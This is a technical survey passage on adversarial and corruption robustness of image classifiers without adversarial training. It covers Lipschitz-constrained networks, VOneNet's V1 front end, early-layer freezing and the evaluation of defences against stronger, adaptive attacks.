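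Training can tighten the bound if the loss includes it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·Lε. The loss is low only when the correct class beats this one too, which happens exactly when the image has a certified radius above ε. Networks trained this way had global bounds several orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary networks. The steepest local slopes found in them were 6–35% of the bound, compared with almost 0% in ordinary networks.

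A penalty that only discourages steep slopes does not guarantee robustness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a network trained with such a penalty that exceeded its intended slope limit on 95% of sampled CIFAR-10 pairs. The robustness of such a network can be tested only by attacking it.

### Orthogonal convolutions

For linear layers, the product bound is exact if every layer is orthogonal, meaning it preserves the Euclidean length of its input. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is also orthogonal, so a square orthogonal layer also preserves the length of gradients on the backward pass, as *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) explains.

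An orthogonal grid of weights is not enough to make a convolution orthogonal, because the filter acts at overlapping positions. A convolution with one channel multiplies each spatial frequency by a number, and it preserves length only if all those numbers have magnitude 1. A blur does not preserve length, because it weakens fine detail. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) shows that, with wrap-around borders, a one-channel filter much smaller than the image preserves length only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

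Convolutions with many channels have more freedom. At each frequency, a convolution with c input and c output channels multiplies a vector of c values by a c×c matrix, and the whole operation is orthogonal if each of these matrices is. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build the matrices from freely trainable weights V:

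$$W = I - 2V(V^{*}V)^{-1}V^{*},$$

where V* is the conjugate transpose. W reverses the part of the signal that lies along the columns of V and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. W is orthogonal whatever values V takes during training, as long as its columns are linearly independent. The price is a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer.

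Other constructions are only approximately orthogonal. One computes a matrix exponential from a truncated series, and *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) reports that the Lipschitz constants of networks built this way deviated from 1 by at most 0.000025. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022), Prach and Lampert instead rescale the weights so that a layer's constant never exceeds 1. Training then brings the weights close to orthogonal. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), Prach and three colleagues compared the speed, memory use and certified accuracy of many such layers. According to Brau and colleagues, that comparison favoured layers with a skip (residual) connection. *Orthogonium* (2026) notes that many recent proposals cover only the plain 3×3 convolution, not the strided and grouped versions that modern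 architectures use.

Orthogonal convolutions prevent a network from amplifying any pattern, coarse or fine. Unlike the filter penalty of Lukasik and colleagues, they pass every spatial frequency at full strength, so they cannot make the network robust by discarding fine texture.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it sets all negative values to zero and so can shrink the margin. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) replaced it with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin.

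Computing the absolute value |x| shows the difference between ReLU and MaxMin. A first layer can map x to the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, which has the same length as x. ReLU keeps only the positive value, |x|/√2. A second layer with weights 1/√2 and 1/√2, the largest equal weights its bound allows, then outputs |x|/2. MaxMin keeps both values and puts the larger first, so a second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 outputs |x|. Both networks have a proven bound of 1, but the ReLU network has half the slope and would give half the margin.

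ReLU is still usable, however. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant, at least when the output is a single number.

### Training for a margin

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can still have tiny margins, so the loss has to be designed to increase them. A common method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the original score exceeds those of the other classes by well over the offset. The resulting robustness is native because the training images are ordinary, but the designer has chosen the norm in advance and, through the offset, roughly the radius.

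The choice of L has a similar effect. Multiplying a trained network's scores by a constant changes the margin and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. During training, however, the scale determines the radius at which the loss becomes small. With two classes and L = 1, an image with a certified radius of 36/255 has a margin of 0.2 and a predicted probability of only 0.55, so reducing the loss still requires a larger margin. With L = 32, the same radius corresponds to a margin of 6.4 and a probability of 0.998, so increasing the margin further barely reduces the loss.

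*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack uses an L2 budget of 0.5, about three and a half times the certified radius.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | – | 0.28 |
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
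| L = 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |
| Adjusted L, offset 3 | 76.93 | 63.06 | 53.04 |
| Adversarial training | 86.99 | – | 61.88 |

A limit that is too strict lowers every kind of accuracy, as the row for L = 1 shows. At L = 128 the certificate greatly underestimates robustness, since it covers fewer than 1% of images while a third are still classified correctly under AutoAttack at the larger distance. Adversarial training still gives the highest accuracy under attack, but it provides no proof of robustness.

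*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising. Lai and colleagues therefore reduce the loss on images that already have a comfortable margin, leaving more of the network's capacity for the others. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6% and clean accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3%.

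### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Lai and colleagues' BRONet has the highest certified accuracies of any convolutional network. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt, which uses no convolutions, does better. It mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and moves information across the image by shifting some channels by one pixel. Hu and colleagues avoided attention, the central operation of transformers, because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three radii, in per cent. AOL is Prach and Lampert's rescaling method.

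| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
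| ImageNet | BRONet | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has two billion weights, compared with 86 million for BRONet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1, which reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. That radius is commonly used for randomised smoothing, which certifies a prediction with high probability by taking a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the image.

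The generated images come from diffusion models and are neither attacked nor corrupted, but they go beyond clean training, so the rows without them are better evidence of what ordinary data can achieve. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt further raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness needs more data than clean accuracy does.

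### Other norms and common corruptions

A Euclidean certificate also covers very small L∞ attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step gives a perturbation of length √3,072/255, or about 55/255. Every image certified at 72/255 therefore withstands any L∞ attack with a budget of 1/255. BRONet, trained without generated images, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 57.2% at that budget. The best network with the filter penalty reached 53.5% under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was about eight points higher than BRONet's.

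The conversion helps little with larger budgets or larger images. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 443/255 (about 1.74), far beyond the radii in the table. In a 224×224 ImageNet image, changing every value by just 1/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.5, so a certified radius of 1 does not cover that change.

Brau and colleagues also state the certificate for other norms. If the scores are L-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, the L∞ radius is M/(2L), because one score can fall and another rise by up to L times the size of the perturbation. The designer then has to bound the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output in each layer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that, for randomised smoothing, converting Euclidean guarantees has given state-of-the-art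 certified L∞ robustness.

Common corruptions mostly lie outside the certified radii. Random noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps has a typical length of 111/255 on CIFAR-10, and brightening a whole image by ten steps has a length of 554/255. A network may still classify such images correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

There is little experimental evidence on whether Lipschitz constraints make networks more robust to natural corruptions such as fog or motion blur. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, 2019) presents the constraints as a route to general robustness, since training on one type of corruption need not help with others. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) connects them in theory to robustness when the data distribution changes. Experiments such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and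 Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), which adds Gaussian noise to MNIST digits, are very different from tests on photographs with fog or motion blur. The main results for BRONet and LipNeXt cover only clean and certified accuracy.

Lipschitz networks may be particularly weak on low-contrast pictures. Reducing the contrast of two pictures to a quarter also reduces the distance between them to a quarter, so the network must give them more similar scores. Its margins on such pictures are therefore likely to be small.

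### Errors in the certificate

The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. A network that confidently classifies a ship as a frog can have a large certified radius around that image. Certified accuracy excludes such images because the test labels are known, but labels aren't available when the network is in use.

The proof also assumes that the software computes L correctly. Many implementations estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it underestimates the norm of each of 32 layers by 1%, the reported radius is 38% too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that attackers could exploit flaws in earlier certification software. Brau and colleagues describe one of its demonstrations, in which the software certified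 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius had a success rate above 98.42%.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and formally verified the code. Another remedy is Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, so it cannot inflate the radius in this way. LipNeXt avoids power iteration, but it trains in low-precision arithmetic and approximates its orthogonal updates, correcting the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole training process.

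## Are robust early layers enough?

A Lipschitz constraint has to hold in every layer, and on ImageNet it greatly reduces accuracy. Making only the first layers robust would be much simpler. Researchers have tried this by either replacing the first layer with a model of the monkey visual system or preserving the first layers as they are early in training. In the main ImageNet comparison, both methods raise a ResNet-50's accuracy on common corruptions by only one to four percentage points. The visual-system model also withstands small attacks, though much of that resistance depends on random noise inside the network.

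### A model of the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process images. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted these responses better also tended to be more accurate under weak PGD attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

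To test whether resembling V1 makes a network robust, they built VOneNet. Its first block imitates V1 and keeps fixed weights, while the rest is a standard network that learns from ImageNet in the usual way. The block begins with 512 Gabor filters, which are striped waves that fade out away from the centre:

$$g(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\Big[-\frac12\Big(\frac{u^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{v^2}{\sigma_y^2}\Big)\Big]\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi).$$

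Here u and v are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by the angle θ, which sets the direction of the stripes. The frequency f sets how fine the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and σ_x and σ_y set the size of the filter. Ordinary networks often learn similar filters in their first layer. ResNet-50's cover only 7×7 pixels, so they cannot vary much in size, while VOneNet's cover 25×25. Dapello and colleagues drew the settings for VOneNet's filters at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys.

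Half of the channels imitate simple cells by applying a ReLU. The other half imitate complex cells. Each combines the responses a and b of two filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle:

$$c = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,(a^2+b^2)} .$$

If stripes in the image match the filter's frequency and direction, a and b are roughly A cos ψ and A sin ψ, where ψ depends on the stripes' position. The complex cell then outputs roughly A/√2 wherever the stripes are. Moving them by a quarter of a cycle can reduce a simple cell's response from its maximum to zero while leaving the complex cell's response unchanged.

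Real neurons respond differently each time the same image is shown. VOneNet imitates this by adding random noise to every unit during both training and testing, with a variance equal to the unit's activation. Dapello and colleagues scaled the activations to match the average V1 response, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. At that activation, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. Later layers must therefore combine many units to recover the image.

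VOneNet is a borderline case of native robustness. Its training images are ordinary, but its later layers learn from features to which the first block has added noise.

### Results on attacks and corruptions

Dapello and colleagues attacked VOneNet with 64-step PGD, using three norms at two strengths each. They averaged ten gradients at every step to reduce the effect of the network's noise on the attack. With a ResNet-50 behind the V1 block, VOneNet was 30.3% accurate at an L∞ budget of 1/255, compared with about 1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The V1 block also made AlexNet and CORnet-S, another model inspired by the visual system, more robust. But half of the attacks were extremely weak. The smaller L∞ budget was 1/1020, a quarter of a brightness step, so rounding to 8-bit colour would erase the change.

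In the NeurIPS reviews of *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), the referees doubted that the attacks were strong enough. One pointed out that PGD's steps were small and that ten gradient samples might be too few. A wider search over step sizes, with up to 128 samples, then lowered VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255 only from 29.15% to 26.0%. The referee supported publication but remained "somewhat skeptical". Models with randomness are hard to attack properly, so the exact accuracy is uncertain.

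The results on ImageNet-C are much weaker. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | VOneNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 |
| Glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.6 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| Snow | 30.1 | 25.2 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 38.8 | 40.1 |

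Pixelation accounts for almost 90% of the net gain. The average over the other 14 corruptions rises by less than 0.2 points. Networks trained to rely on low frequencies also improve on noise and pixelation and get worse on fog and low contrast.

Dapello and colleagues report an 18-point improvement over the ordinary network in the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on corruptions. Accuracy on corruptions rose by about one point, so nearly all of the improvement comes from higher accuracy under attack.

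### Filters or noise?

Dapello and colleagues removed parts of the V1 block and found that its noise contributed much of the robustness to attacks. But the noise and the V1 features together gave more robustness than the sum of their separate effects.

A large share of the robustness remained when the noise was used in training but switched off during the attack, so the noise does more than confuse an attacker. Training with it seems to make the later layers rely on features that withstand small changes.

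The test of noise alone added noise to an ordinary ResNet-50, and one of the NeurIPS referees asked whether the ResNet's activations had the same scale as VOneNet's. The scale matters because the noise has a variance equal to the activation. The signal is only 0.57 times as large as the noise at an activation of 0.324, but 5.7 times as large at 32.4. Unless the scales matched, the test may have understated the effect of noise alone. Another referee suspected that the noise protects against attacks and the filters against corruptions, and thought the ablation results supported this.

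The ablations also test the theory that robust networks ignore fine detail. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the high-frequency Gabor filters made VOneNet less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur. If VOneNet resisted attacks because it relied mostly on coarse patterns, removing those filters should have made it more resistant. The result makes more sense given Maiya and colleagues' finding that attacks on ImageNet work mainly at low and middle frequencies.

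### Later front ends

Later work reaches different conclusions about whether the first layer needs to resemble a brain. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that a V1-like front end helps only if its responses match those of real V1 neurons. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) claims that a front end made of wavelets, a general family of localised waves, resists attacks better than the monkey model. These conclusions may not conflict, because a front end that helps against attacks does not necessarily help against corruptions.

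In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added a model of the processing that occurs before signals reach the cortex. For Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images, they removed the noise from the V1 block. This version fits the definition of native robustness better than the original because nothing corrupts the features during training.

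The 2024 survey also describes an ensemble of V1 models, each designed for a particular attack or corruption, so building it requires knowing in advance which ones are likely. Another network learned to classify ImageNet pictures and predict recordings from macaque V1 at the same time, so its resemblance to V1 came from training.

### Early robustness that fades

If ordinary training produces a robust first layer but later makes it less robust, a special design might not be necessary. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern.

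They first trained linear classifiers on features from different depths of a ResNet-50 and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Training with AugMix, mixup or a modern combination of techniques narrowed the gap in the deep layers but left it almost unchanged in the shallow ones. Standard ways of improving robustness therefore seem to change the early layers very little.

They then followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared its features for clean images with its features for corrupted copies. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X hold the features of one clean image and the same row of Y those of its corrupted copy, after subtracting each feature's average over all the images. The common linear version of CKA is

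$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where the norms are the square roots of the sums of squared entries. The result is 1 if the corruption leaves the similarities between images intact, and it approaches 0 as they disappear.

In the first layer and the first group of blocks, CKA declined during training, and it declined more under severe corruptions. In the deeper groups, it fluctuated without a steady fall. An estimate of how much information the clean and corrupted features share also fell in the early layers but not in the last group.

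Stable features are not necessarily useful. A layer that measured only an image's average brightness would barely react to noise but would be almost useless for telling cats from dogs. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested how the early layers affect the rest of the network. They took the shallow weights from an early, a middle and a late stage of training, froze each set, and retrained the remaining layers. When they perturbed the images, the loss rose more gently with the early weights than with the late ones, where it rose steeply even after the deeper layers had been retrained. The networks were meant to differ only in their frozen weights, so this is better evidence of cause than the CKA curves.

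### Freezing and reverting the first layers

Yang and colleagues propose two changes to training. Early-phase stabilisation trains the whole network for a while, then freezes the shallow layers and continues training the deep ones. Asymmetric weight reversion saves a copy of the shallow weights early on, restores it later, and then trains the restored layers at a much lower learning rate. Neither method adds weights to the network or needs corrupted training images.

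One of the methods they compare these with is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after a small change e to them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+e).$$

Each update first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This resembles one-step adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image.

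The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. Gabor layers build Gabor-shaped filters into a network without VOneNet's full model of V1.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Gabor layers | 37.5% |
| Ordinary training | 39.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 39.8% |
| VOneNet | 40.3% |
| Early freezing | 42.5% |
| Weight reversion | 43.1% |

VOneNet's gain of 1.1 points is close to the 1.2 points in the original experiments. The poor result for Gabor layers suggests that filter shape alone is not enough. Weight reversion reached 46.5% with strong augmentation, but the ordinary network in the comparison had no such augmentation, so that figure does not measure how much reversion adds.

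The SAM figure needs some caution. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same two lead authors, gives a nearly identical comparison but lists 39.8% for a different method, TVM. The two methods may have the same score, or one of the labels may be wrong.

Differences between training runs could also matter. *Suppress and Diversify* reports that a related method's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds on ResNet-18. That method includes random steps, which may widen the range. Even so, the 0.6-point difference between early freezing and weight reversion is too small to rank them.

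The benefit also depends on the architecture. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, early freezing cut mean corruption error from 88.3 to 72.6 for a Wide-ResNet-50, but only from 95.8 to 92.8 for MobileNetV2. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point for both networks.

### Does training have to find the robust features?

Tests of when to freeze the shallow layers complicate the idea that robustness emerges early. Yang and colleagues froze these layers in a ResNet-18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Robustness declined slightly with later freezing, but every setting did better than ordinary training. Freezing at epoch 0 appears to mean keeping the layers' random initial weights. If so, training does not have to produce robust features for the method to work. The benefit may come from preventing the first layers from adapting too closely to clean images.

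That would fit Wang and colleagues' observation that networks learn coarse patterns before fine detail. When Yang and colleagues added single waves to the test images, both interventions reduced errors mainly at middle and high frequencies.

Yang and colleagues used corrupted images to choose settings, though not to update the weights. They froze the early layers during the period when clean and corrupted features were most alike, which they could identify only with corrupted images. This probably helped early freezing very little, because the timing hardly mattered. Reversion was more sensitive to timing. Its accuracy peaked with a reset at epoch 20 and dropped with a reset after epoch 35, and the researchers measured this on the corrupted benchmarks themselves.

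A second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, has ten other types of corruption and provides a partial check. Yang and colleagues combined early freezing separately with AugMix, AutoAugment, CutMix, label smoothing and dropout. Corruption error fell in all five cases on ImageNet-C but rose in three on ImageNet-C̄, so the benefit does not extend reliably to unfamiliar corruptions once training includes other techniques. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.6 points in every case except AugMix.

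Gains were also small on real photographs taken in poor conditions. The researchers used their pretrained networks to label the parts of driving scenes photographed in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average score rose from 42.4 to 42.5 with one segmentation system and from 38.9 to 39.6 with another.

Yang and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss as they moved images along random directions, and they describe the result as evidence of reliability in the worst case. But the loss usually rises far less along random directions than it does in the worst case. They ran no adversarial attacks. Early freezing may help against such attacks, but these measurements do not establish that.

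### Where does the network lose its robustness?

*Suppress and Diversify* appears to put the problem at the other end of the network. It examines a fully trained ResNet-18 and calls a feature robust if a corruption changes it little relative to the change in the image. For an image x with corrupted copy x̂, and a feature map z that becomes ẑ, the condition is

$$\frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-\hat x\|} < \gamma ,$$

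where γ is a chosen threshold. Many features in the first layer satisfied this condition. The share fell steadily with depth, under both noise and fog.

This is consistent with early robustness fading. One paper compares the same layers at different times, while the other compares different layers at the end of training. A first layer can become less stable during training and still finish more stable than the layers after it.

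The two measures also respond to different changes. Suppose brightening every image adds the same amount to one feature. CKA stays at 1, because it subtracts the average first, but the ratio above records a change. A layer could look stable by CKA and fragile by the ratio.

The ratio at a given depth measures the combined effect of all the layers up to that point, so a shortage of robust features in deep layers does not mean that the damage begins there. If each of nine stages enlarges the effect of a corruption by 20%, the effect is about five times as large at the end, even though no stage is worse than another.

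To test the first layer's influence, Yang and colleagues ranked its filters by stability and switched off either the more stable or the less stable half. They then trained linear classifiers on clean images at several depths. Keeping the more stable half gave a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy at every depth. This suggests that changes in the first layer carry through to the last, although the gap alone can mislead because a network with lower clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

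The method in *Suppress and Diversify* uses the same idea during training. Over the first few epochs, it compares the first layer's responses to clean images with its responses to copies with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the most stable half of the filters, replaces the rest with rearranged copies of the stable ones, and then freezes the layer. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 42.7% on ImageNet-C, almost the same as the 42.5% for early freezing. The method uses corrupted images to choose filters, so the result is not strictly native, and this selection seems to add little to freezing alone.

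One result seems to conflict with the idea that further training erodes robust early layers. A ResNet-18 scored 34.4% on ImageNet-C when the selected filters kept learning at a rate of 0.1, compared with 34.8% when they were frozen and 32.9% with ordinary training. In the weight reversion experiments, however, performance fell sharply when the restored layers learned at that rate. The first layer's starting point may therefore matter as much as protecting it afterwards, although the differences are within the range that random seeds can produce.

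Applying the selection deeper in the network was less effective. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 33.2% with the method at the third layer, 32.1% at the seventh and 30.6% at the ninth, which is below ordinary training. Clean accuracy also fell, from 69.2% to 66.5% at the ninth layer. Deep layers have to keep adapting to the classes they distinguish, so freezing them early in training does not work. But if they learn only from clean images, the training loss does not directly penalise them for amplifying the changes that get past the first layer.

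## Which claims survive stronger attacks?

VOneNet's referees suspected that the attacks on it were too weak, and the same doubt applies to other claims of native robustness. An attack can fail because small changes to the image don't change the network's answer, or because the network's gradients don't lead the attack to the changes that would (gradient masking). Robust accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

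Claims of robustness without adversarial training have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were described as secure against white-box attacks but without proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to uninformative gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model. The other two defences used adversarial training.

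### When a zero gradient is harmless

Robustness can be real even when the gradient is zero. The thresholding layer that Schmidt and colleagues added to an MNIST network has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to find an attack. The layer still protects the network, because a change of 0.1 cannot move a nearly black or white pixel past the threshold.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven broken defences, does something similar with colour photographs. It replaces each colour value, from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros marking which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If colour values are spread evenly, about 62% of them are within 0.031 of a threshold. An attacker who can shift each value by that much, roughly 8/255, can therefore change the code for most values in the image.

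Thermometer encoding without adversarial training had reached 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget in its designers' own tests. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They kept the encoding when computing the network's output, but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at about half of it.

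Hard steps like these can produce bad gradients. So can random noise, which changes the gradient from one pass to the next. Very deep computation, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans an image before classifying it, can make gradients vanish or explode.

### Signs of masking

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and many small steps should work at least as well as one large step. If the results break these rules, the attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

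- One-step attacks work better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Even with an unlimited budget, an attack leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another network, which suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. BPDA, a stronger white-box attack, lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

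Networks can mask gradients even without a deliberate defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in networks trained on images of voting ballots. A small convolutional network and a ResNet-20 were often so confident that rounding errors reduced their gradients to zero. VGG-16's accuracy did not fall steadily as the budget for AutoAttack's version of PGD grew.

A network can also pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add noise.

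### Attacks designed for one defence

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes varied attacks, evidence that they have converged, and adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after that defence is final. AutoAttack uses varied attacks and checks convergence automatically, but it is not adaptive because it runs the same four attacks on every network.

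By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected from recent machine-learning conferences. Most of these added no robustness. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised an unsuitable loss. Suppose an attack only minimises the correct class's score. Given two candidate images, it will select one where the correct class scores 3 and the best rival scores 1, which the network still classifies correctly. It will pass over one where the correct class scores 4.5 and a rival scores 4.6, which the network misclassifies. Even a perfect optimiser would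 therefore miss the adversarial example.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept and make the network's output jump, so the gradient at one point reveals little about nearby points. When a loss is this hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes use attacks that need only the network's scores or decisions. They conclude that no standard program can replace adaptive testing, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

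### Networks that add noise

If a network draws new random noise r each time it runs, one gradient describes only one draw. The attacker needs the gradient of the average output, which Tramèr and colleagues write as

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \;\approx\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over n random samples. The error in the average shrinks only as 1/√n, so an attack that uses too few samples can be much too weak. Suppose the noise in each gradient entry has a standard deviation five times the size of the true value. With one sample, a sign-based step moves 58% of the pixels in the right direction and raises the loss by only 16% as much as a step using the true gradient would. With 10 samples this rises to 47%, and with 128 samples to 98%. An attack with many steps also averages out some of the noise across steps, so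 it may need fewer samples per step.

Two of the defences in the 2018 study failed for this reason. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step of a longer attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers had said it was computationally impossible to attack over many more random choices, but averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

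Noise can also make a network look weaker than it is. If a network misclassifies an image in 5% of its runs and the attacker checks it 100 times, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 99.4%. A fair test classifies the finished adversarial example again with fresh noise. For the network that resized its images, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

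VOneNet's robustness holds up fairly well under stronger attacks. The wider attack search that its reviewers prompted lowered its score by only about three points, and much of its robustness remained when the noise was switched off.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that a network could match the best adversarially trained ones without any adversarial training. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable with the top three models on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was five points above the best.

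Their network is a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. It receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32×32 pixels down to 4×4, with random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour added to each copy. Because it trains on these noisy images, it would not count as natively robust even if its scores had held up under stronger attacks.

The network also makes predictions from its intermediate layers, and CrossMax combines them. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest remaining score across predictors from all of that class's scores. The final score for each class is the median across predictors, or the kth highest score when the predictors are layers of one network.

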